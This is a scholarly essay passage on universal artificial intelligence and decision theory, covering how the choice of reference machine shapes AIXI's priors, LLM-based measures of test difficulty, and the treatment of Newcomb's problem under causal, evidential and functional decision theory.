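In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a large language model as the reference machine for an intelligence test. He wants to test AI systems that may become more capable than the people testing them, so the difficulty of a question can't depend on who has solved it. A language model is in principle a universal machine because it can use the text it generates as working memory, provided that text can grow without limit.

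A program for this machine is a prompt in ordinary language. Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each word, so a word with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Hernández-Orallo calculates difficulty by adding to this length the base-2 logarithm of the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that the model processes when it runs the prompt. If a prompt has ten words at three bits each and the model processes 1,024 tokens to produce the answer, the difficulty is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. The logarithm is included because someone searching for the program has to spend time running it as well as finding it.

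The questions ask for the continuation of a series, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which the program "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" generates. A question is valid only if no program of nearly the same complexity gives a different continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this test, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, except Albania" also gives a different continuation, but it doesn't invalidate the question about countries because the exception makes the program too complex.

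The proposal fixes the machine, so anyone who runs the same frozen version of the model with the same settings gets the same difficulty for a given prompt, even before any AI system has solved the question. Human concepts also have short descriptions on this machine. A minimal Turing machine would need a long program to list the kings and queens of England, but a language model needs only that short request. It should also give "green" a shorter description than "grue", since people use "green" far more often. In a test of twelve language models, Hernández-Orallo measured the difficulty of questions with a 14-billion-parameter model and found a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success rate.

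These advantages come from a bias towards what people have written. Hernández-Orallo says the model's prior is usually that of human language in a particular culture. A solver who had never heard of England could be very intelligent and still fail the question about its monarchs, which the scale would rate as easy. The ratings also depend on which reference model is used, and some models are better at recalling facts than at transforming them. The correlation is only weak evidence that the scale would suit a very different kind of intelligence, because the twelve models learned from text similar to the reference model's.

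The test also covers only prediction. If an agent used a language model's probabilities to weight environments, it would weight each danger by how often and how readily people write about it. This might be better than weighting dangers by how simple they are on an arbitrary reference machine, but it could still keep the agent from trying an action that nobody had tried.

### Treating the prior as subjective

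One response to the remaining freedom is to accept it. Subjective Bayesians regard a prior as a statement of what an agent believes before it sees the evidence. On this view, AIXI's optimality can depend on the reference machine without this being a defect, since every calculation of expected reward is relative to someone's beliefs. Decision theory is a method for acting on beliefs and doesn't have to supply them. A subjectivist who thinks hell is very unlikely can still criticise a dogmatic agent for staying on the left arm, because the agent gives up expected reward under her own prior.

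The strongest objection is that more evidence may not bring agents with different priors into agreement. Subjectivists often defend their view by arguing that it does. The invariance theorem supports this defence for prediction, because changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter say that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. If two observers, one with an ordinary prior and the other with a dogmatic one, watch the same million pulls of the left arm, they will come to agree about that arm but not about whether pulling the right one leads to ruin.

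Subjectivism also makes Bayes-optimality much less of an achievement, because every computable policy, even one that ignores its rewards, comes arbitrarily close to optimal under some universal prior. A subjectivist can say that an agent acts well according to its own prior, but the same would be true of almost any agent if its prior could be chosen after its policy.

### Counting only claims that hold on every machine

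A stricter response is to discard every claim that depends on the machine. McQueen and Müller (2026) take this position for induction in *Realism about the external world*, a debate about *Algorithmic Idealism*, which Müller defends. According to this view, a first person's momentary state is fundamental, not a physical world. In the simplest version, each state is a finite string of bits, and a normalised form of Solomonoff's probability gives the chance of the next bit. The theory makes only predictions that hold whichever universal machine defines that probability.

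As a run of 1s grows, the probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 1 on every universal machine. The exact probability after twenty 1s depends on the machine, so the theory does not determine it. The machine must also stay the same as the run grows. Otherwise one could choose, for each length, a machine that makes a 0 likely to come next, and the probability of another 1 would not approach 1.

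McQueen and Müller stress that two universal machines differ little by statistical standards. If one coin is fair and another lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the second is about 400 million times as likely to give 1,000 heads in a row, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the run. For two universal machines, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a string never exceeds a fixed limit. McQueen and Müller compare the restriction to long strings with perturbation theory in physics, which works when a certain quantity is small and which physicists use successfully without defining "small" exactly.

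However, people need predictions about particular strings of finite length. Algorithmic Idealism is supposed to explain, among other things, why a person should expect ordinary experiences next rather than the fate of a *Boltzmann brain*, a brain that forms by random fluctuation and soon disintegrates. Yet for any state, however much information it contains, some universal machine makes disintegration the more probable continuation. McQueen and Müller rely on the practice of algorithmic information theory to judge when a string is long enough. That judgement assumes that the compiler constant is small compared with the string, which rules out strange machines but gives no criterion for strangeness.

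The objection is more serious for agents, because hardly any rankings of policies hold on every reference machine. If two deterministic policies could ever earn different rewards, some universal mixtures favour one and some favour the other. Results such as the asymptotic optimality of BayesExp do hold on every machine, but they guarantee nothing about an agent's performance over any finite part of its life.

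### Fitting the machine to the known world

Hibbard takes the opposite approach and builds knowledge of the world into the weighting. He proves that all agents score the same when finite-state machines of the same size have equal weight and never return to an earlier state. He then proposes describing environments in an ordinary programming language. The programs have a fixed amount of memory and no recursion, so each is a finite-state machine, and limiting their length keeps the number of environments finite. A random-number source can supply chance events.

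Actions and observations in this model are numbers, and the language includes arithmetic. Hibbard expects short programs that combine arithmetic with conditions to respond mostly smoothly, so that similar actions have similar results. Suppose an environment gives more reward the closer a dial is to 20. An agent that has tried 17, 18 and 19 can guess that 20 is worth trying, which it could not do if the settings were unrelated symbols. Hibbard describes this as skewing the distribution towards environments like the physical world. He thinks any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people develop by using their minds in that world.

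This meets Wolpert and Macready's demand that anyone who prefers a method say what structure the problems have. The strongest objection is that the known world contains only what people have observed, whereas a prior matters most for what they have not. Hume said that experience could not justify inferring the unobserved from the observed without circularity. The objection matters in practice for agents because two languages can describe everything observed so far equally well and still lead to different predictions about an action that nobody has tried.

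Even ordinary programming languages leave room for such disagreements. Suppose that in one language a reward is 0 unless the program sets it. A program that gives reward 0 forever after the agent pulls the right arm can then stop setting rewards, while a program that gives reward 1 forever after the same pull needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes ten bits and program length determines the weights, the first program is 1,024 times as likely as the second. In a language where rewards are 1 by default, the ratio is reversed. Both languages have the same arithmetic and describe falling stones and planetary orbits equally briefly, so no fact about the physical world favours one default over the other.

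## How Newcomb's problem fits into the formal framework

The reference machine determines the weights on environments, but whichever machine is used, an environment responds only to the agent's actions. Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's disposition, because it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, notes that AIXI's framework excludes this, since the reward for an action cannot depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

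One can still encode the problem with policies, environments and values in at least three ways. All three apply the definitions directly, and none is a theorem of Leike and Hutter's. The best act differs between them.

### Paying after the act

In the simplest encoding, the environment sets the payoff after the agent acts. It pays 1,000,000 dollars if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if it takes two. This is an ordinary environment with a short program, and one-boxing is optimal in it. The anti-predictor becomes an environment that pays 0 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is optimal there. The universal mixtures that made AIXI take one box or two used this encoding for the predictor and anti-predictor.

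Two-boxers can fairly object that this is a different problem. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes are fixed before the agent chooses, whereas here the agent's choice causes the money to be there, so even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

### A copy of the policy in the environment

The second encoding keeps the order of events. For any computable policy σ, the environment runs σ's program on the history so far before the agent acts, and fills the opaque box if σ would take one box. An anti-predictor instead fills it if σ would take both boxes. The agent then receives whatever is in the boxes it takes.

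| | Opaque box | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, σ takes one box | Full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Predictor, σ takes two boxes | Empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Anti-predictor, σ takes one box | Empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Anti-predictor, σ takes two boxes | Full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

For a given σ, the opaque box is already full or already empty, whether the being is a predictor or an anti-predictor. Two-boxing therefore earns 1,000 more in each of the four rows, so it is optimal whichever policy the environment contains and however the rows are weighted.

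However, a two-boxer never receives 1,001,000 from a predictor that contains the two-boxer's policy. The predictor's copy takes two boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the agent receives 1,000. Only an agent whose policy differs from σ can collect the larger sum in the first row. Optimality here is defined by comparing policies within one fixed environment, so the contents of the box stay the same while the agent's policy varies.

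Two-boxing can lose this advantage if the agent plays repeatedly. Suppose σ takes one box until the agent has taken both, and then takes both in every later round. An agent that takes both boxes in the first round earns 1,001,000 then and at most 1,000 in each round after that. With a discount rate of 0.9, its value is about 0.10, compared with 0.999 for always taking one box. The environment responds only to past acts, so one-boxing is better for the same reason that keeping a good reputation is.

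### Scoring each policy against its own copy

The third encoding gives each policy its own environment. If ν_π is the environment that contains π, the score of π is

S(π) = V(π, ν_π)

The scores are the amounts in the original payoff table, where one-boxers do better with the predictor and two-boxers do better with the anti-predictor. When one-boxers point to their wealth, they mean the scores with the predictor.

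S is not a Legg–Hutter score, because a Legg–Hutter score averages every policy's value over the same environments, whereas here the environment changes with the policy. In a fixed environment, an agent that picks one of two policies at random never does better than the better of the two.

Hoang describes a predictor for which this fails. An agent must choose one of n opaque boxes, and the predictor knows the probability that the agent assigns to each choice. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. The agent therefore chooses an empty box with probability at least 1 − 1/n, which is 90 per cent for ten boxes. With two boxes, an agent that is almost sure to choose a particular box almost always gets nothing, but an agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time.

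Hoang's predictor is close to an anti-predictor, since it rewards an unexpected choice. Hoang compares the result to the no-free-lunch theorems and concludes that a decision algorithm can choose the option it rates highest in many problems but not in all.

### Predicting AIXI

The last two encodings require a computable policy, and AIXI isn't computable. AIXI chooses between acts by comparing their values in the universal mixture. A program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, but the values depend on ratios of these probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can rise and fall. A program therefore can't determine whether the act that is ahead now will stay ahead. Meulemans and colleagues cite a stronger result by Leike and Hutter, that no program can produce a sequence of guesses guaranteed to converge to AIXI's choices. If AIXI is modified to accept any act within a small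 margin of the best, the guesses do converge, but no program can compute when.

This rules out a program that predicts AIXI after every history. It doesn't rule out a correct prediction in a single Newcomb problem, because "fill the box" and "leave it empty" are both computable, and one of them is right. Some versions of AIXI are also easy to predict. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI take one box every time, a program that always predicts one-boxing is right for as long as the dogma holds.

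AIXI's own choice depends on how it weights the encodings, since its class contains environments of the first two kinds. Suppose that when AIXI faces the boxes, it gives weight c to environments that pay after the act as the predictor would, weight d to those that pay as the anti-predictor would, and the rest to boxes that are already full or empty. The expected lead of one-boxing is then

999,000c − 1,001,000d − 1,000(1 − c − d) = 1,000,000(c − d) − 1,000

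AIXI takes one box only if c exceeds d by more than 0.001. If settled boxes get no weight, this condition reduces to the 0.5005 threshold from the original comparison.

Experience can change these weights. Suppose an agent tossed a coin to choose in 20 earlier rounds and found the million exactly when it took one box. An environment that fills the box after the choice produces this pattern without any extra information. One that fills it beforehand needs a table of the 20 choices, which takes about 20 bits and reduces its weight by a factor of about a million. AIXI would then learn to take one box, much as it learns which slot machine lever pays. An agent that has always taken one box gets no such evidence, because a box that is always full fits its record equally well.

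### Sequential causal and evidential decision theory

AIXI updates its weights on percepts but not on its own acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) drops this restriction. In the paper, the agent's model includes a *hidden state* s, such as the contents of the opaque box, and gives the probability of each of the agent's acts in each hidden state. These probabilities must all be positive, because the agent couldn't work out what would follow from an act with probability zero.

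The agent's probability for the next percept e, after history h and act a, depends on its decision theory:

- action-evidential: Σ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)
- causal: Σ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

Both sums run over the hidden states, and μ stands for the model's probabilities. The causal agent treats its earlier acts, but not the act it is considering, as evidence about the hidden state. A third version, which Everitt and colleagues call policy-evidential, also conditions on what the agent would do in all later situations. There is no separate policy-causal version. They prove that planned future interventions leave the probability of the next percept unchanged, because an intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state.

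In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is full half the time and the model's link between contents and choice is 99 per cent reliable. Each version values four simple policies as follows, in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take two boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
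| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take two boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse to look. The policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box as highly as not looking, but it knows it wouldn't keep to that plan. Once it had seen the million, taking the second box would gain it another 1,000 dollars and would no longer be evidence about whether the million was there. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks.

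The causal agent does worse in another example, where it can pay 300,000 dollars before the prediction for a contract that fines it 2,000 if it takes two boxes. It signs because the contract causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, which leaves the agent with 700,000 instead of 501,000. The evidential agents expect 990,000 without the contract.

The ranking reverses in a problem where a parasite makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, and petting adds 1 to utility. The evidential agent expects −7 if it pets the kitten and −2 if it doesn't, so it refrains. The causal agent expects −4 if it pets the kitten and −5 if it doesn't, so it pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause the parasite, so Everitt and colleagues count refraining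 as a mistake.

If the agent can also pay a doctor 4 units for a cure, the two evidential versions disagree. Healthy agents always meet a kitten, and infected ones meet one a fifth of the time. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for the cure. Even before meeting a kitten, the policy-evidential agent counts its policy of not petting one as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't pay.

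Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because each loses in some of the examples. Their formalism explains why the first two encodings of Newcomb's problem disagree. Any model with several hidden states can be turned into one with a single hidden state by treating the uncertainty as chance in the environment's responses. This leaves the observable probabilities and the evidential agents' choices unchanged, but makes the causal agent act like the action-evidential one. The encoding that pays the agent after it acts amounts to this conversion. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

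### One distribution for acts and percepts

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) combines this evidential approach with a universal prior. Its agent, *joint AIXI*, applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of acts and percepts, as if one program had generated both. It then chooses the act with the highest expected reward, given the history and that act. Conditioning on an act gives more weight to hypotheses that made it likely, so Wyeth and Hutter describe the agent as following a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory.

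Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with equal weight. In the first, the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 and the opaque box is full. In the second, the agent takes one box with probability 0.1 and the opaque box is empty. When joint AIXI considers taking one box, the weight of the full box rises to 0.9, and when it considers taking two, that weight falls to 0.1. It therefore expects 900,000 dollars from one box and 101,000 from two. An agent that ignores its own act keeps the weights equal and expects 500,000 from one box and 501,000 from two. If the hypotheses instead describe an anti-predictor, with the opaque box empty in the first and full in the second, joint AIXI expects 100,000 from one box and 901,000 from two.

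Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail to learn. The worry is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses describes the history that the agent helps to produce. Wyeth and Hutter look for an actual failure by letting an adversary choose the acts.

They find one in an environment with two acts, 0 and 1, where the reward always equals the act. For some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the rewards, conditional on those acts, falls towards zero. These sequences can't be computable, since a program would then generate the whole history and Solomonoff's distribution would learn it. AIXI's mixture learns the rule whatever the acts are, because it gives this environment a positive weight.

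A small correction removes this failure. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the distribution learn to predict every deterministic environment in the class, whatever acts the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with random elements, but leave the question open. They also don't know whether the original joint AIXI ever fails when it chooses its own acts, since it might never produce a sequence that causes the failure.

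### Agents inside their own model

Meulemans and colleagues study the same kind of joint prediction in worlds with several agents. Each agent assigns weights to *universes*, which generate both its acts and its percepts. It updates these weights on both, then plans by action-evidential decision theory. If the agent's policy and the rest of the world are independent in the prior, an agent that plans in full behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so any difference comes from a *coupling* between the policy and the rest of the world in the prior.

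A prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent illustrates coupling. Each copy earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. An agent that treats its partner's act as fixed, and assigns probability q to the partner cooperating, expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting. An agent that knows the acts will match expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

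Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always couples policies and environments. Describing one agent twice takes little more space than describing it once, so universes with similar agents have shorter programs. They see this as a reason to expect similar agents to behave alike.

Coupling also depends on the choice of prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a prior can link an agent to others unlike it. The remixing lemma's method gives an extreme example, a prior that assigns weight 0.45 to a universe where the agent takes one box and finds it empty, 0.45 to one where it takes two and the opaque box is full, and the remaining 0.1 to all other universes combined. After conditioning on its act, an agent with this prior expects at most 182,000 dollars from one-boxing and at least 819,000 from two-boxing. The prior is as universal as one that gives high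 weight to universes with Newcomb's predictor.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1 if the prior gives the true universe a positive weight. This condition is the grain of truth that AIQI also needs. Reflective oracles can again supply it, and Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective versions of AIXI as an excellent approach but point out that these agents still have unlimited computing power. A predictor that contains a reflective AIXI can also belong to that agent's class. Even then, if the agent assigns weights to environments and not to universes, it treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both.

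### When environments have access to the policy

The third encoding suggests a larger class, in which an environment receives the agent's whole policy as an input. Ordinary environments belong to it because they can ignore this input. Leike and Hutter's proofs don't cover the larger class, but most of their arguments still work there, as inferences from the proofs and not as theorems of theirs:

| Result for ordinary environments | In the larger class | Reason |
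|---|---|---|
| One can shrink a universal prior to make room for any environment | Holds | The lemma concerns only the weights |
| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Holds | The buddy environments are still in the class |
| Any computable policy can score within ε of the maximum | Holds | An environment that rewards only that policy can have nearly all the weight |
| Some universal prior makes all policies tie over a finite lifetime | Holds | The scrambling needs one bit for each possible history instead of one for each step |
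| A random choice between policies scores their average | Fails | Hoang's predictor rewards unpredictability |
| Every known environment has an optimal policy | Fails | See the example below |

Two policies can swap ranks more easily in the larger class, which includes environments with access to the policy. Among ordinary environments, they can swap only if they act differently after a history that both can reach. An environment with access to the policy can give a reward of 1 to agents that would go left in some situation and 0 to all others, even if that situation never arises. An example is the inverse predictor, which rewards agents according to what they would do in the standard Newcomb problem.

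An environment can lack an optimal policy if its reward depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose there is an infinite numbered list of such situations, and the reward is 1 − 1/n if the nth is the first in which the agent would go left, or 0 if the agent would never go left. An agent that would first go left in situation 10 gets 0.9, and one that would first go left in situation 100 gets 0.99. For every policy, another gets a higher reward, so no policy has the highest value.

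Asymptotic optimality is a weak test of how an agent handles predictors of this kind, because a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty and takes the remaining 1,000 dollars has no shortfall. Inq's guarantee for computable environments also doesn't extend to a world that contains a copy of Inq, because Inq is not computable.

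## What the results imply for ranking decision procedures

One-boxing earns more under some encodings of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing earns more under others, and a universal prior can put nearly all its weight on either kind. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument against ranking decision theories:

1. One decision procedure is better than another if it earns more on average across problems.
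2. An average needs weights on the problems.
3. Rationality does not fix the weights.
4. Therefore no decision procedure is better than another outright.

The argument also assumes that the ranking changes with the weights. If one procedure ranked higher under every weighting, it wouldn't matter that nobody can say which weighting is correct. The theorems prove this assumption for policies. If two deterministic policies could ever earn different rewards, some universal mixtures favour one and some favour the other. But causal and evidential decision theory are procedures, not policies, and the theorems don't directly compare two procedures that start from the same beliefs.

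### Ranking priors and ranking procedures

Suppose again that an agent faces either Newcomb's predictor or the anti-predictor, that neither ever errs, and that the agent can't tell which one it has met. An evidential decision theorist takes one box only if she gives the predictor a weight above 0.5005, while a causal decision theorist always takes both. Their average earnings, in dollars, depend on how often the predictor really turns up and on what the evidential agent believes:

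| True weight of the predictor | Weight the agents believe | Evidential agent earns | Causal agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 601,000 | 601,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 601,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 401,000 | 401,000 |

When the evidential agent's beliefs match the true weights, she never earns less on average than the causal agent, because she picks the policy with the higher average payoff. Reversing the weights reverses the ranking of one-boxing and two-boxing, but it doesn't put causal decision theory ahead. The causal agent leads only when the evidential agent has overestimated the predictor's weight, which is a fault in her prior. The anti-predictor example therefore shows that a one-boxer can have the wrong beliefs, not that her decision theory is no better than causal decision theory.

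Hoang makes this distinction by splitting an agent, Alice, into an epistemic system that estimates rewards and a decision system that acts. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor estimates the probability that Alice will take one box, then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with that probability. If the predictor knows no more about Alice than she does, she learns nothing about the box from her choice, and two-boxing has the higher expected reward. If the predictor knows nearly everything, one-boxing has the higher expected reward. If Alice assigns probability q to the predictor having data that reveal her choice, and otherwise thinks it knows only what she knows, her expected reward from one-boxing is higher by 1,000,000q − 1,000 dollars, so she should take one box if q is above 0.001. Two agents who use the same decision procedure can therefore choose differently because they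 have different beliefs about the predictor's data.

In a paper on reasoning about logically impossible suppositions, Soares and Fallenstein give an account of good decisions that also separates beliefs from procedures. They want to define a process that takes a description of a problem and a set of preferences and identifies the best available decision. Nobody could run such a process, but defining it would show a full understanding of what makes a decision good. Because the description is an input, the definition doesn't have to specify how likely the problem is.

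Fixing the prior leaves the disagreement over how to compute expected value. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) writes the three theories as nearly identical formulas. Each picks the act a that maximises an expected value V:

- evidential: E[V | a]
- causal: E[V | do(a)]
- functional: E[V | do(the agent's decision procedure outputs a)]

The term "do" means setting one thing directly and changing only what depends on it. Setting the act leaves the contents of the opaque box unchanged, whereas setting the procedure's output also changes any prediction made by working out that output. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential and functional formulas both give 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two. The causal formula gives 1,000 dollars more for taking two boxes, however likely the opaque box is to be full.

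Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who found that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should judge its acts. They add that the three theories' formulas agree whenever an act correlates with the rest of the world only through its effects. This is normally true for an agent at a slot machine, so all three theories keep it on the left arm if its prior is dogmatic and let it try the right arm if its prior is better. Results about AIXI in such environments therefore show how much the prior matters and don't favour any of the theories.

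Even with accurate beliefs, evidential decision theory does not always earn the most. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent may have termites that would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether she has them, sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The evidential agent pays when she gets the letter, because she reasons that paying means she has no termites. The causal and functional agents refuse, because paying does not affect whether they have termites. If one house in a hundred has termites, agents who would pay lose 10,990 dollars on average and agents who would refuse lose 10,000.

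The ranking by average earnings reverses if one counts only people who received the letter. Among them, payers lose 1,000 dollars each and refusers lose 1,000,000, because refusers receive the letter only when they have termites. An earnings test must therefore specify which agents it averages over, as well as how often each problem arises.

For an evidential agent, "the same beliefs" must include beliefs about her own acts, and these can trap her much as a dogmatic prior does. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, she can take 1 dollar or 100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs 1,000 dollars. If she nearly always takes the 1 dollar, taking the 100 is a sign that a ray has struck, so she expects that taking it would lose her 900 dollars, and she takes the 1. Her beliefs are accurate,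 but so are those of an agent who nearly always takes the 100 and therefore keeps taking it. Causal and functional agents take the 100 dollars in either case, since they don't treat the act as a cause of the ray.

Two-boxers can reject the earnings test altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) as arguing that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. If that is right, the sceptic's opening premise is false and the argument fails. But two-boxers who reject the test can no longer use average earnings to defend their own theory, for example by pointing to the termite letter.

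### Criteria that need no weights

Some standards compare options without averaging. The best known is dominance, but it eliminates no policies in the class of all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who said in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Dominance between single acts cannot serve as a neutral way to judge decision theories, because each theory has its own version of it. Two-boxers rely on dominance because taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this comparison changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, which assumes the causal way of imagining alternatives. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while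 the sum remains 7,336. If the prediction changes along with the agent's procedure, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off.

Dominitz and Manski describe two further criteria. *Maximin*, which Abraham Wald studied, chooses the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, first subtracts what an option earns in each situation from the most that any option could earn there. This difference is the option's regret, and the criterion chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the two infallible beings, the figures in dollars are:

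| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest earnings | 0 | 1,000 |
| Largest regret | 1,001,000 | 999,000 |

Both criteria favour two-boxing. But if the list also includes a predictor with 2,000,000 dollars for one-boxers, the largest regret of two-boxing rises to 1,999,000 dollars, and minimax regret favours one-boxing. If the list includes a being who leaves both boxes empty for everyone, the lowest earnings are 0 for both policies, so maximin ranks them equally. With these criteria, we must decide which beings belong on the list instead of how much weight each one deserves.

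Including every computable environment doesn't help. Maximin ties all policies, because the environment that always pays zero gives each of them a worst case of zero. Minimax regret doesn't tie them, because nobody regrets anything in an environment where every policy earns zero. Its recommendation is to toss a coin at every step, as an argument close to the no-free-lunch proofs shows. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the discount rate is 0.9:

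1. For any endless list of lefts and rights, consider the environment that pays 1 at each step while the agent's actions match the list, and 0 forever from the first mismatch. A policy that follows the list has a value of 1.
2. Draw the list by tossing a fair coin for each entry. Whatever the agent's policy, its first k actions match with probability 2^(−k). Its average value over the lists is therefore 0.1 × (1/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.81/8 + …), which is 1/11.
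3. Every policy therefore has a value of at most 1/11 on some list, and a regret there of at least 10/11. Computable environments come arbitrarily close to this, because a program can store the early entries and the later ones have little weight.
4. A policy that tosses a coin at every step has a value of exactly 1/11 on every list. Its regret doesn't exceed 10/11 in any other environment, because it always has a probability of 2^(−k) of copying the best policy's first k actions.

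A policy that learned from its rewards would do worse by this criterion. If it stopped choosing at even odds after an unbroken run of full rewards, some list would give it a regret above 10/11. But on a slot machine whose right arm always pays and whose left arm never does, the coin-tosser earns on average half of what it could, however long it plays.

Dominitz and Manski defend minimax regret only over a realistic set of environments. They think intelligence lies in choosing that set, and they call someone a nihilist who considers so many possibilities that credible information goes to waste. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "credible" and "realistic". Deciding which environments are realistic enough to count requires a judgement much like the one needed to choose the weights.

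### How far evidence and simplicity constrain the weights

Someone might reject the premise that rationality leaves the weights open, and say that rationality requires agents to learn from evidence and to prefer simple hypotheses. These requirements could support a ranking of decision procedures even if they permit many weightings, as long as the ranking holds under all of them.

Whether a policy stays ahead of a rival when the prior changes depends on how much its wins outweigh its losses. Let G be the sum of the policy's weighted leads in the environments where it earns more than the rival, and let L be the same sum for the rival. The policy is ahead on average if G is greater than L. If another prior raises or lowers each weight by at most a factor of c, G can shrink to G/c and L can grow to cL, so the policy is sure to stay ahead if G is greater than c²L. With a weight of 0.6 on Newcomb's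 predictor and 0.4 on the anti-predictor, one-boxing has a G of 599,400 dollars and an L of 400,400 dollars, so its lead survives any change of weights by a factor of up to about 1.22.

Changing the reference machine can alter the weights far more. If the compiler constants between two machines are ten bits in each direction, c is 1,024, and a policy is sure to stay ahead only if its G is more than about a million times its L. For example, a policy that collects an obvious reward at every step can pass this test against one that refuses it, if environments that punish collecting it are complex enough. The theorems about universal priors allow arbitrarily large changes of weight, so they don't rule out such rankings.

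Relevant evidence can overcome a large difference in priors. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the anti-predictor, and both beings are right 99 per cent of the time. She then watches two one-boxers find the million. Each sighting multiplies the odds for the predictor by 99, so the predictor is now almost ten times as likely as the anti-predictor.

No record of past rounds can distinguish the predictor from a being that acts like the predictor until tomorrow and like the anti-predictor afterwards, so the odds between them stay where the prior put them. If the switching being needs ten more bits than the predictor on one machine, the simplicity prior makes it 1,024 times less likely. On another machine, with compiler constants of ten bits in each direction between the two machines, it can be 1,024 times more likely. A similar problem arises for acts that an agent never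 tries.

Evidence and simplicity can therefore support a ranking, but the theorems limit how much support they can give without a further restriction on the reference machine. Someone who thinks rationality includes such a restriction can reject the sceptic's premise, but they need to argue for it, since the definition of a universal prior doesn't include such a restriction.

### Counting only fair problems

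Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow evidential decision theory, or only to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't learn from such cases which theory is better for making decisions, and they propose to compare theories only on *fair* problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.

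They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers", and she doesn't care why someone takes one box. The inverse predictor fails this test because it pays agents according to what they would do in the standard problem. The being meant to cancel it out also fails, and ruling out both stops the exchange of ever more inverted predictors. The anti-predictor passes because, like Newcomb's predictor, it responds to the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

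Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory appears to do better than causal and evidential decision theory on fair problems. They give the example of a blackmailer who holds information whose publication would cost her and her victim 1,000,000 dollars each. She can start an unstoppable program that will publish it unless the victim sends 1,000 dollars, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Threatened causal and evidential agents pay, since 1,000 dollars is less than 1,000,000, so they are profitable targets. A functional agent refuses, so an infallible blackmailer leaves her alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability e, refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, so the functional agent refuses as long as e is below 0.001.

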